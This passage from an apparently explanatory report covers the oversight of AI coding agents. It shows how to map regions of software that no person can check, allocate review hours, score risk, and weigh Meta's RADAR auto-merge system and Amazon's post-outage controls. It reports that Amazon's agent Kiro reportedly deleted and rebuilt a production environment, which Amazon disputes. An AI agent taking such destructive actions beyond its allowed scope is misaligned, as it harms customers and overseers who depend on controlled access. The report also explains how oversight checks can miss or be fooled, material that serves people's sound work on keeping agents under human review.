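By this stage an organization has several measures for each region, and they often conflict. For example, reviewers may comment on most changes to a service that none of them can check, and ignore changes to another that two engineers know well. To build a map, the organization has to decide which measure counts most when this happens. Later it should compare the map with what went wrong.

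### Six regions of an invented company

A company that sells subscriptions online has divided its software into six regions. This table combines its records for the past six months with its test results:

| Region | AI share of changes | People with recorded knowledge | Substantive review | Direct test | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 35% | 4 | 62% | All six people failed | 5 |
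| Login | 20% | 3 | 55% | Two people passed | 5 |
| Data pipeline | 80% | 1 | 12% | One person passed | 4 |
| Billing reports | 70% | 2 | 15% | Not tested | 4 |
| Build scripts | 90% | 0 | 5% | All three people failed | 2 |
| Marketing site | 85% | 1 | 8% | One person passed | 1 |

The data pipeline moves customer data between systems, and the build scripts turn the code into a version the company can release. The review column covers only agents' changes. Severity runs from 1, for a brief annoyance, to 5, for a failure that could cost customers money or let strangers into their accounts.

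The direct test used ten changes, five with planted faults. To pass, each person had to find at least four faults and reject no more than one sound change. For payments, the company tested the four people with recorded knowledge and two colleagues who thought they might know enough. None of the six found more than two faults. The four had written or reviewed much of the code, but agents had since reworked how it converts currencies.

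### Multiplying the scores

One way to combine the columns is to score each from 1 (good) to 5 (bad) and multiply the scores. Here the company scores AI share and review in bands of 20 percentage points. It gives a 1 for four people with recorded knowledge and a 5 for no such people. A passed test scores 1, a missing test 3, and a failed test 5.

| Region | AI share | Knowledge | Review | Test | Severity | Product |
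|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build scripts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1,250 |
| Billing reports | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 720 |
| Data pipeline | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 400 |
| Payments | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Marketing site | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Login | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 60 |

Payments ranks level with the marketing site, near the bottom of the list. It has the worst possible scores for both the test and severity, but its good records cancel them out.

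Car manufacturers had the same problem with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for listing the ways a product or process can fail. They used to rate each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the ratings. An article in Quality Digest (2020) compares two failures that both score 240. One is a minor annoyance that occurs often and usually reaches the customer. The other can kill someone, though inspectors catch most cases.

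The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2008) suggested that manufacturers not use the product of the ratings as their main measure of risk. Its 2019 handbook, written with its German counterpart, replaced the product with a table that gives severity the most weight. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists General Motors, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen among the companies that accept the new handbook.

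Adding the scores doesn't help, because payments gets 15 points and the marketing site 16, which makes payments look slightly safer. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building measures such as country rankings, explains that a good score can offset a bad one under both methods. It recommends a different approach when a gain in one area shouldn't make up for a loss in another. This applies to blind spots, because many comments don't help if the people writing them can't find the faults.

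### Asking first whether anyone passed the test

The company can instead give each region a status by answering questions in order:

1. Has the region accepted AI-produced work? If not, it can't be a blind spot. If attribution is too poor to tell, the company continues as if the answer were yes.
2. Has any available person passed a recent test? If so, the region is checkable. If everyone who seemed likely to pass has failed, it is a blind spot. Otherwise its status is unknown.
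3. How severe would a failure be? The company sorts the regions within each status by severity and uses the other columns to break ties.

| Region | Status | Severity | Rank by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Blind spot | 5 | Joint fourth |
| Build scripts | Blind spot | 2 | First |
| Billing reports | Unknown | 4 | Second |
| Login | Checkable by two people | 5 | Sixth |
| Data pipeline | Checkable by one person | 4 | Third |
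| Marketing site | Checkable by one person | 1 | Joint fourth |

Payments is now at the top. The data pipeline is not a blind spot, although people comment on few of the agents' changes there and its one expert could leave.

This rule relies heavily on the test, which people can pass by luck. Someone who flipped a coin for each of the ten changes would pass about 3.5% of the time. If six people did so, the chance that at least one passed would be 19%. A company that keeps testing people until someone passes should therefore retest that person with new faults.

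Fixed rules also discard information. Quality Digest describes a factory that added a cheap electrical sensor to a drill press to keep the drill from running if a part was out of position. Mounting errors disappeared, but the new FMEA table would still rate the problem a high priority because it gives detection the least weight. The company should keep the original columns beside each status so that people can see when the rule gives an odd result.

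One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues proposes a heat map that marks "blast zones", modules with both high technical debt and little human understanding. That combination is dangerous, but agents can also write tidy code that nobody on staff can check. A map that required both would miss the payments module if its code were tidy.

### Keeping "unknown" as its own value

To calculate a product for billing reports, the company had to give its missing test a score. It chose 3, the middle value, without evidence. A score of 1 would have lowered the product from 720 to 240 and put billing reports below the data pipeline. A score of 5 would have raised it to 1,200, just below the build scripts.

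A separate "unknown" status shows people that the next step is to run a test. Bodkin and colleagues do something similar in their comprehension audits, where the result is "Unable to Assess" if a meeting doesn't take place in time.

The map should also give the reason for each gap, because the remedy depends on it. If nobody has taken the test, the company can schedule one. If it can't tell which changes came from agents, it needs better attribution.

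The recorded figures are uncertain too. In the simulation by Cury and Avelino, crediting AI with some of the code changed the ranking of the most important developers in 85 of 120 results. Small changes like these can matter when a company multiplies scores. If one of the four people in payments turned out to know nothing about it, the product would double from 100 to 200, but the region's status under the rule would stay the same.

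### How the choice of region changes the result

Login looks safe in both tables, but it consists of four modules:

| Module | All changes | Agents' changes | Agents' changes with a human comment | People with recorded knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 70 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sessions | 60 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Two-factor codes | 40 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Account recovery | 30 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| **Login as a whole** | **200** | **40** | **22** | **3** |

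Agents made two-thirds of the changes to account recovery, and people commented on only 10% of those. The two people who passed the login test, which asked about passwords and sessions, both fail when the company tests them on account recovery, and nobody else is likely to pass. Account recovery lets people into an account when they have lost their password, so a fault there could be as serious as any in login.

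Scored separately, account recovery has a product of 2,500, twice that of the build scripts. The company would have found this blind spot even by multiplying the measures if it had drawn the regions differently.

Software researchers face a similar choice of whether to study software by file, package or module, which Posnett, Filkov and Devanbu (2011) discuss in *Ecological inference in empirical software engineering*. The title refers to the risk of drawing conclusions about the parts of a group from data about the whole. In *The Use of Summation to Aggregate Software Metrics Hinders the Performance*, Zhang, Hassan and colleagues (2017) recommend trying several ways of combining measures. They found that researchers who only add measures up often underestimate how well a model can predict defects.

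A practical starting region is a piece of software that one person could reasonably review. The company can then split any region whose parts have very different figures. Single files are too small to use as regions, because most would have too few changes to measure, and someone can understand each file without knowing how the files work together.

A summary should name the modules that are blind spots and give their severity, instead of showing a single color for the whole service. If each service took the status of its worst module, most large services would look bad. For example, if each module had a 3% chance of being a blind spot, independently of the others, 78% of services with 50 modules would contain at least one.

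### Links between regions

The build scripts have a severity of 2 because a broken build usually only delays a release. But they also prepare payments and login for release, so an agent that accidentally removed a security setting from them could affect both services without stopping the build. The company should therefore raise the severity to 5 and record the reason. It shouldn't do this for every connection, or nearly every region would soon have a 5. The decision should depend on how much harm an unnoticed fault in one region could do in another.

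Regions can also affect each other without a direct connection in the code. Suppose an agent adds a "partly refunded" status to payments. The billing reports code counts every payment not marked "refunded" as full income, so it now overstates revenue. One person might be able to check the payments change and another might be able to check the reports code, but neither would notice the problem unless they knew how the reports use payment statuses.

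Version-control history can help find these links, because developers often change connected files together. *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures* (Cataldo, Mockus and colleagues, 2009) compared several kinds of dependency using data on 154 developers. "Logical" dependencies, which link files that were changed together, explained more of the variation in how failure-prone code was than direct connections in the code or dependencies between people's work. A company should leave out bulk edits, since an agent that reformats 500 files in one commit would make all of them look connected.

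*Putting it All Together*, a Microsoft Research study, likewise combined dependencies between components with records of who had worked on each one. A company mapping its blind spots can add important links between components as separate regions and test whether anyone can check a change that affects both sides. Code that several services share, such as a date-handling library, also needs its own entry.

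Areas are also linked when they rely on the same person. If the data pipeline's only expert is also one of the two people who passed the login test, that person's resignation would turn the pipeline into a blind spot and leave login with one expert.

### Testing the map against later incidents

If the map is right, people should have more trouble fixing problems in flagged regions than equally severe problems elsewhere. They may take longer to find the cause, get the first fix wrong more often, or let more defects reach users.

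Ginac predicts, more specifically, that teams that rely more on AI will take longer to diagnose a failure, measured from when someone notices it to when the team identifies the cause. They should take no longer to notice the failure, since that depends on monitoring. The delay should appear only when the failure involves behavior that none of the responders understood beforehand, and differences in measured understanding should account for the delay.

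A fair comparison also has to allow for other causes of slow diagnosis, such as complex code, poor monitoring, staff turnover and inexperience with incidents. Ginac lists three results that would count against the prediction:

- Teams that rely heavily on AI understand their systems as well as other teams do.
- They understand less but diagnose unfamiliar failures just as quickly.
- They are slower, but the other causes fully explain the difference.

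Nobody has run this study. The nearest direct evidence comes from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, an experiment with at most 35 participants in which AI tools sped up programming but slowed later work that required understanding, such as finding bugs. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that a ten-minute fix can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system, but these times are illustrative rather than measured.

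The company has to test people before an incident, because they may learn how the code works while repairing it. Incident reports can't replace that test. Amazon disputed press reports blaming AI for incidents at its online store in March 2026, saying that only one involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In the one involving the tool, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Ginac notes that the public record doesn't show what the engineer knew.

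So the company should save a dated copy of the map and record the following for each later incident:

1. When the fault went live, when someone noticed it, when someone identified the cause, and when the repair was finished.
2. Whether the first fix worked and whether the fault had reached users.
3. Which region was at fault and its status on that date.
4. Who or what found the cause.

After a year, the company might have eight incidents in flagged regions, three of them with failed first fixes, and 12 elsewhere, two of them with failed first fixes. The failure rates are 38% and 17%, but if the flags were unrelated to whether first fixes fail, chance alone would make flagged regions look at least this much worse about 30% of the time. To reliably detect a difference between 40% and 20%, the company would need about 80 incidents in each group. At 20 incidents a year, that would take at least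 eight years. A useful test will probably require several companies to pool their data, or a company to count smaller problems, such as changes that it had to correct soon after release.

The results could also mislead if the company flags the payments region and then trains people to check it. Later repairs may go well because the map was useful, but the flag would look like a mistake. Comparing each incident with the region's status on the date it occurred partly solves this problem.

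Agents may also do the repairs. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one participant said that when people can't understand buggy code, the team has AI analyze and fix it, then runs regression tests to check that existing features still work. Repairs in a blind spot could therefore be quick, which would shorten outages but wouldn't show that anyone could find a fault the tests had missed. The company should analyze these repairs separately and check whether the fixes last.

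A low number of defects is harder to interpret, because, as with reversed changes, people may not notice faults in code they don't understand.

### Wheeler's prediction

Wheeler predicts that a direct measure of human understanding will show which AI-heavy systems have trouble with incidents, and that the truck factor will not. Systems with a healthy truck factor but little human understanding should take longer to repair, need more help from other teams, and more often need a second fix because the first one failed. The difference should appear when a new kind of incident requires people to work out how the system behaves.

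The six regions show what this would look like, with the number of people with recorded knowledge standing in for the truck factor:

| | Someone passed the test | Nobody passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more people with recorded knowledge | Login | Payments |
| Fewer than three | Data pipeline, marketing site | Build scripts |

The billing reports region is missing because the company hasn't tested anyone on it. If Wheeler is right, and the regions are otherwise similar, repairs in payments should go as badly as in the build scripts, while repairs in the data pipeline should go about as well as in login. If recorded knowledge still predicts how repairs go better, repairs in payments should go about as well as in login instead.

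Wheeler would concede if the truck factor predicted incident outcomes in AI-heavy systems as well as it did before AI wrote much of the code. But Wheeler gives no figure for its earlier accuracy, so researchers would first have to establish one from older systems. If the truck factor predicted outcomes less well than before but was still of some use, that would count against Wheeler's claim that the link between authorship and understanding has disappeared, but it would support the advice not to rely on the truck factor.

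Wheeler says nobody can run the full experiment yet because it needs a way to measure understanding across a whole system and team, continuously and without disrupting people's work. Existing measures cover individuals and small pieces of code. Wheeler's requirement may be stricter than necessary. Researchers could test people by hand on a sample of regions and then wait for incidents, and they could study the truck factor's record without any new measure of understanding.

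Wheeler also expects that when a team's systems outgrow its understanding, its figures will stay stable or improve until an unfamiliar incident exposes the gap. This prediction is harder to test, because almost any surprising outage would seem to confirm it.

### Looking back at defects and reviews

A company can learn more from ordinary defects, which are more common than major incidents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Chan and colleagues, proposes that AI companies regularly look back at a random sample of AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments, and logs of how someone monitored a training run. For each item, the company would record:

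- whether a person reviewed it and how;
- how much AI helped with the review;
- what defects it had and how severe they were;
- whether someone found each defect during review, between review and release, or after release.

The company would then report, by severity, the share of items with defects and how long it took to find the defects. If this share rises while the amount of oversight stays the same, the work may need more oversight.

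To use the method for a map, the company should also record each item's region and the region's status when the work was accepted. Here are invented results for 40 agent changes each in login and payments:

| When someone found the defect | Login | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| During review | 6 | 1 |
| After review, before release | 2 | 1 |
| After release | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** |

Three of the five defects found in payments reached users, compared with two of the ten found in login. Payments may have the lower count because its reviewers find fewer of the defects that exist, rather than because its code is better. The numbers are too small to be sure, but they suggest that a company should look at when people find defects as well as how many they find.

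Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in scientific work, and that "human review" can mean anything from a glance to a detailed audit. Existing checks may also be better at catching human mistakes than AI mistakes. This is especially serious in a blind spot, because the people who recheck the work later may be no better at finding faults than the original reviewers. The company could bring in an outside expert to recheck a few changes from each region.

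Bodkin and colleagues object that these figures arrive late and come with no threshold for when a company has automated too much. They are therefore a poor trigger for stopping work, but a company can still use them to check whether last year's map was right.

### When the map goes out of date

A staffing change can suddenly make the map wrong. If the data pipeline's only expert leaves, that region becomes a blind spot unless someone else can pass the test. A reorganization can have the same effect if it moves the expert to a team that won't release them in time. The company should update the map after either change instead of waiting for a quarterly review.

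A surge of agent changes is easier to miss because the same people still work there. The company could let a test result expire after six months, or once agents have changed 20% of the region's lines since the test. In a pipeline of 40,000 lines, agents that change 2,000 different lines a week would reach the 20% limit in four weeks. A map updated every 13 weeks would be out of date for about nine of them.

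The 20% limit is arbitrary, and the company should adjust it after seeing how well people do when it retests them. Line counts can miss small but important changes, such as the one that caused the duplicate charges in Ginac's payment example, so a change to a region's central design should trigger a new test too. When a result expires, the company should mark the region as unknown rather than uncheckable, because its expert may still be able to check it.

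Older records should also count for less. *Decaying Socio-Technical Congruence as a Method to Account for Architectural Changes* (Wagstrom, Herbsleb and Carley, 2009) examines how well people's coordination matched the dependencies in their work. In a large open-source community, gradually reducing the weight of older data made the measure more informative. The study covered coordination, not knowledge, but the company could try the same approach with review comments. If a comment lost 10% of its weight each month, it would have 28% of its original weight after a year.

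### How targets distort the map

Suppose the company requires human review for 90% of agent changes. In billing reports, agents made 200 changes in the past six months. People approved 100 of them and commented on 30 of those. Over the next six months, agents make another 200 changes, and people approve 184 but still comment on only 30. The share with any human review has risen from 50% to 92%, but the increase is all silent approvals. If the map used any human review instead of substantive review, the region's score would improve from 3 to 1, although people may know no more about the code.

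Requiring comments would invite reviewers to write "Looks good" or paste in an AI-generated remark. A target for the number of people who know each region would encourage people to make trivial edits without studying the code. A team could hide account recovery by merging it back into login, or leave a region untested so that nobody could call it a blind spot. The company should therefore record changes to the regions' boundaries and set a deadline for testing severe regions whose status is unknown.

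Targets for speed can discourage checking. Ginac notes that in 2024, developers at Amazon had shipped 79% of one agent's automatically generated code reviews without further changes, which the company presented as an achievement. The code may have been good, but a team that wants to raise this figure has a reason not to look for faults.

Test results can be manipulated too, so Wheeler advises treating any measure of understanding as an estimate that someone may have tried to inflate. New questions and planted faults make the results harder to inflate.

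Tavantzis and colleagues recommend reporting comprehension scores only for teams and keeping them out of individual performance evaluations, so that people feel able to admit what they don't know. But the map has to include some names, or the company won't know which regions are at risk when someone leaves. The company could list the people who passed, so that colleagues know whom to ask, without recording who failed.

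Each quarter, the company should also retest a few randomly chosen regions, using examiners from outside the teams responsible and setting no target for the results. If regions have improved on the map but not in these retests, people have probably learned to improve the figures without learning to check the work.

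## Using the map to direct oversight of AI agents

Two regions can have the same low review figures and need different treatment. In one, an engineer who could catch most faults rarely looks at the agents' changes, so giving that engineer more time to review them would help. In the other, nobody can tell a good change from a bad one, so more review time would achieve little until someone learns the code. If no one does, the organization needs another way to limit the damage.

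### Spending 100 reviewer hours a week

A simple formula estimates the loss that an hour of review avoids:

loss avoided per hour = n × f × c × L

Here n is the number of changes a reviewer examines in an hour, f is the chance that a change contains a serious fault, c is the chance that the reviewer catches the fault, and L is the loss if it reaches users.

Suppose an online retailer has 100 reviewer hours a week to check AI agents' changes in four regions of its map. One region, fraud checks, is a blind spot, and people can check the changes in the other three.

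| Region | Agent changes a week | n | f | c | L | Loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks | 120 | 2 | 1% | 10% | $100,000 | $200 |
| Pricing | 120 | 2 | 1% | 70% | $50,000 | $700 |
| Shipping | 160 | 4 | 1% | 70% | $10,000 | $280 |
| Internal dashboards | 300 | 6 | 2% | 80% | $500 | $48 |

Reviewing everything would take 210 hours. If the retailer starts with the work where a fault would cost the most, it spends 60 hours on fraud checks and 40 on pricing, and avoids an expected loss of $40,000 a week. If it sets priorities by the last column instead, it spends 60 hours on pricing and 40 on shipping, and avoids an expected loss of $53,200 a week.

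But that plan leaves fraud checks with no review and an expected loss of $120,000 a week. Suppose two engineers each spend ten hours a week for four weeks learning the region, which raises c there from 10% to 70%. Each hour spent reviewing fraud checks then avoids $1,400 in expected losses. With 60 hours on fraud checks and 40 on pricing, the retailer avoids $112,000 a week, or $58,800 more than before. The training takes 20 hours a week away from shipping, which costs $22,400 over the four weeks. The retailer recovers that cost in the first week after the training ends.

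The retailer can get n from its records and c from a test with planted faults, although people probably catch more when they know they are being tested. The other two numbers are less certain, and f is especially hard to estimate in a blind spot because people there find few of the faults. It helps to check how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. Before the training, for example, fraud checks would take priority over shipping for hours only if a fault in fraud checks cost more than $140,000.

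The formula also treats reviewers as interchangeable. If only one person can check pricing and has 15 hours a week, each of the other 45 hours of review will save much less than $700. The formula leaves out what people learn by reviewing, too. Someone who studies the agents' changes to fraud checks may eventually be able to judge them, but the retailer should plan those hours as training and test the person at the end.

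### Choosing a response to a blind spot

Training someone is usually the best response where faults are serious and agents will keep changing the code. It may not take long, since newcomers in Borg and colleagues' experiment extended AI-assisted code about as quickly as other code. Bodkin and colleagues propose that after a failed comprehension audit, an executive should be responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline, and auditors should then verify the fix. Assigning an expert from another team is faster, if the company has one and that team can spare them.

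Some code is too tangled to learn in a reasonable time, so the company may need to simplify or rebuild it. Megawarne told LeadDev that architecture is about "intellectual control", and recommends breaking a system into manageable components. An agent can write the new version, but a person has to make the design decisions, or the company will end up with another region that nobody understands. Rebuilding can also introduce faults, so it makes sense to start by separating the part that could do the most harm.

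Tests can help even if no one learns the code, as long as someone can state the right result. A finance manager might know that refunds must never exceed the original payment, and an engineer can turn that rule into a test. To check the tests themselves, *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) recommends mutation testing: making small deliberate errors in the code and checking that a test fails. Suppose a fraud check should hold orders above $5,000. If someone changes the code to hold orders of $5,000 or more and every test still passes, no test covers an order of exactly $5,000.

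Automated reasoning goes further by using mathematical logic to analyze what a program can do. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS) combines it with AI to find rare bugs in open-source software that the most advanced models miss. But neither tests nor proofs can reveal that a rule was left out or written wrongly.

Narrowing the agents' permissions works fastest. The retailer could let agents propose changes to fraud checks but not merge them, or limit how many changes they make. Halving that number would cut the expected loss there by about $60,000 a week without using any reviewer time, but it would delay some useful work and would not fix faults already in the code.

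Requiring a named person to approve each change gives the company someone to hold responsible. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), practitioners were more willing to review AI-authored changes that had an identifiable owner after the merge, a limited scope, and evidence beyond automated checks. But requiring someone to approve a change doesn't give them the knowledge to check it, and may not secure their attention either. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, thinks people who repeatedly approve AI actions soon stop looking closely (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). Named approval therefore probably works best for a few important decisions.

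If the company can easily undo a change, it can check less beforehand. It might release the change to 1% of customers and keep the previous version ready. This works well for the layout of a shipping label but badly for payments, because restoring the old code doesn't return customers' money. The company also needs some way to notice a fault, which may take months in a blind spot.

Finally, the company can accept the risk. Agents' changes to the dashboards have an expected loss of $3,000 a week. Reviewing every change would take 50 hours and avoid $2,400 of that loss, which is probably less than the reviewers' pay. The company should record who accepted the risk, why, and when someone will reconsider, because if managers start setting prices from one of those dashboards, its faults will cost far more than $500.

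An organization can combine these responses. For fraud checks, the retailer could restrict the agents this week, add tests over the next two weeks, and lift the restriction once someone passes the test.

### Scoring changes for risk before review

Some companies decide for each code change whether a person needs to review it. Meta has published the most detailed results. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a year, changes per developer rose by 51% and lines of code per human-merged change rose by 106%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

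Meta uses a machine-learning model to predict how likely each change is to cause an incident in production. The paper gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If 50 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the model would flag 1,000 changes, including 30 of the 50. About one in 33 flagged changes would be dangerous, compared with one in 200 of all changes. That makes f in the formula six times as high, so an hour spent reviewing flagged changes avoids six times the loss of an hour spent on randomly chosen ones, if the flagged changes are no slower to read and no harder to judge.

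Meta's system, RADAR, uses this score to decide which changes can skip human review. A change by an AI agent goes through four steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law, and any agent task that Meta hasn't approved for the system.
2. The risk score has to be low enough. Tasks with a good safety record qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, and other tasks if it is among the safest 20%.
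3. An AI reviewer reads the change. It has to find no sign of risk and be at least 8 out of 10 confident.
4. The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then merges.

A change that fails any of the first three steps goes to a person. Agents' recurring tasks also need few reversals, few rejections by people and 60 days without an incident. Meta sets a daily limit of at most 2,000 merged changes for each task and permanently bars some tasks that have caused incidents.

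RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them at one-third the rate. When Meta relaxed the risk-score limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, Adams and colleagues saw no sign that safety got worse.

These results don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it handles changes that already look safe. Those changes should cause fewer incidents even if its AI reviewer contributes nothing. In the example with 10,000 changes, before any review, the unflagged changes cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. A fairer test would send a random tenth of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

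Other scores predict review effort instead of danger. Osmani describes *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort*, a study of 33,707 pull requests by agents that used signs such as file types and size to predict which ones would take the most work to review. A team could return those to whoever submitted them before a reviewer spends time on them, which raises n instead of f.

A risk score can't replace the map, because it rates one change at a time. Agents could make hundreds of changes to a service, each too safe to need human review, until nobody recognizes the code. Adams and colleagues think faster review is worth some loss of shared knowledge for now, but say this may change as RADAR handles more. A company could reduce the problem by also requiring human review of some low-risk changes in severe regions where few people can check the work. Sending a risky change to a human reviewer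 isn't enough if it's in a blind spot, so the company should hold it until someone can judge it or another safeguard is in place.

### What Amazon changed after its outages

Amazon tightened its controls after two sets of outages that press reports linked to AI tools. The company disputes much of that reporting.

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. LeadDev says the outage lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had reportedly chosen to delete and rebuild an entire production environment. Amazon says the interruption was brief, affected one of its 39 regions, and resulted from a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. On either account, someone or something had too much access, so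 narrowing permissions was a sensible response.

The outages at Amazon's online store in March 2026 were much larger. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says that one on March 2 led to about 120,000 lost orders and one on March 5 led to 6.3 million. The March 5 outage followed a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process.

According to the same documents, Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. For each change, engineers had to get reviews from two people, record the change in an internal approval tool, and pass automated checks based on the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction" and promised longer-term safeguards, some using AI agents and others fixed rules.

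It is unclear how much AI contributed to the incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon maintains that AI-written code played no part. It says its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have, and that it has updated its internal guidance. It denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and it told Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for every AI-assisted change.

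The reset and the denial can both be accurate, because the reported rules cover every change to the most important systems, whether a person or AI wrote it. Osmani recommends the same principle, "Tier by risk, not by author". This approach also helps companies that can't reliably tell which code came from AI.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on what the reviewers know. Two reviewers who each independently catch 70% of serious faults together catch 91%, while two who each catch 10% together catch only 19%, or fewer if they share a misunderstanding. Amazon's rule would therefore help most in systems its engineers already understand. The reports date from the start of the reset, so they don't show whether it reduced outages.

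Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Amazon has since revised its role guidelines to emphasize results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses. This may reduce the pressure on engineers to accept agents' work just to show that they are using AI.

### Why some checks should be random

If the retailer reviews only the changes it considers risky, it will never find out how many faults are in the rest. Its priorities could be wrong because someone misjudged a region's severity, or because unlabeled AI work made a region look safer than it was.

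Risk scores can make such mistakes worse. A model trained on past incidents can learn only from those that someone noticed. If faults in the tax code go unnoticed for a year, the model will rate changes there as safe, so fewer people will review them and the faults will be even less likely to be found. Meta's requirement of 60 days without an incident has the same weakness when problems take longer than that to appear.

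Random checks avoid this because the choice doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the risk. Say the retailer merges 1,000 low-risk changes a week without human review, then picks 20 of them at random for its reviewers to examine closely. After ten weeks, they have found serious faults in four of 200 changes, or 2%. That suggests about 20 faulty changes a week, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from five to 50. The reviewers might have found more faults by examining 200 high-risk changes instead, but they would have learned nothing about the low-risk ones.

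Bodkin and colleagues recommend that auditors choose some audits at random or spread them across the organization's units. Spreading them ensures that small but important regions get checked, though the company then has to weight the results. Suppose it examines 20 of 100 changes in one region and finds two faults, then examines 18 of 900 in another and finds one. Each fault in the first region stands for five, and the one in the second stands for 50, so the estimate is 60 faulty changes in 1,000, or 6%. Without weighting, three faults in 38 changes would give 8%.

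As with audits, the estimate will be too low if the reviewers miss faults. In a blind spot, they might miss all of them, so the company should use its best available experts for random checks and bring in an outsider where it has no experts.

The retailer might set aside ten of its 100 hours for this. It will usually catch fewer faults in those hours than in the other 90. But if it discovers that a supposedly safe region is full of faults, it can use all its hours better from then on.

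### Whether people still need to read the code

Two years ago, Osmani advised reviewing every line of AI-generated code, but *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, September 2026) withdraws that advice. Every change still needs some kind of review and a person who owns the decision to release it, but that person doesn't always have to read every line. How quickly a team can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo failures that the checks miss.

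Osmani discloses an interest in this. *Profile of a curious engineer*, on Osmani's website, says Osmani works at Anthropic on the coding agent Claude Code.

One argument for this position is that people miss too many bugs when they read code. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. Osmani infers that most of these bugs had got past careful human reviewers, perhaps because code that fails in production often looks fine in a diff.

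That result supports adding AI review, but it doesn't show that AI can replace human reviewers. Anthropic counted only bugs that had got past its existing checks, and the automated reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of them. It might also have missed some of the bugs that people had caught.

Osmani also cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which developers said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. Yet only 14% of the 570 classified review comments were about defects. Developers used others to share context, teach colleagues or suggest better approaches. Osmani concludes that "the machines will review it" is a weaker answer than it sounds. If people at a company stop reading code, they need another way to spread that knowledge.

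Engineers have long trusted the output of older code generators without reading it. Those tools gave the same output for the same input, so engineers could certify a tool once. Osmani notes that AI can write different code each time it gets the same request, so engineers have to rely on the checks they build around it. Similarly, Meta can approve a fully predictable code transformation once and skip AI review of each resulting change, but RADAR examines each change that a language model generates.

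The most extreme example in *Agentic Code Review* is Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who works alone, ships about 40 pull requests a day, and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand, and so knows what each change is for without having read it. An automated gate checks each change before it merges. Osmani warns that this approach wouldn't carry over to a team with many users and an old codebase.

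Some evidence suggests that reviewing less code is risky. Osmani cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high AI use, the number of pull requests merged without review rose 31%, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better. Faros sells tools for this market, and the figures don't show that the missing reviews caused the incidents.

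Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October about AI companies' own research, set a stricter standard than Osmani, though not in direct response. They see "no reason to accept AI review as adequate" until there are breakthroughs in safety research. They want human oversight to remain until a company can present a strong safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. They point out that even two projects aiming to fully automate AI research describe safety as an unsolved problem. People also have to understand the code that monitors and restricts AI agents before they can rely on it.

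The two positions are closer than they appear. Bodkin and colleagues want people to understand the work, and they accept that AI companies may find ways to build that understanding other than reviewing code. In their audits, people explain the design and how the software behaves, which someone might manage after running experiments and reading only the critical parts of the code. Osmani would still keep a human reviewer on payments code.

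They differ over what to do when the person who owns the decision can't judge the work. Osmani lets that person decide how closely to examine each change. But deciding which parts of a change are sensitive takes some knowledge of the code. Ginac's payment engineer, who approved the changes that caused duplicate charges, would probably have seen no need for a closer look. Osmani's approach is therefore reasonable in regions where a test has shown that the owner can do some suitable kind of check. In a severe blind spot, the owner's approval adds little, so the stricter standard makes more sense.

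### Whether AI reviewers miss the same faults as AI authors

An AI reviewer is most useful if it catches faults that the AI author missed. Osmani worries that when agents write, review and judge the code, they have "broadly correlated blind spots", especially if the models come from the same family. All of them may then confidently approve the same mistake.

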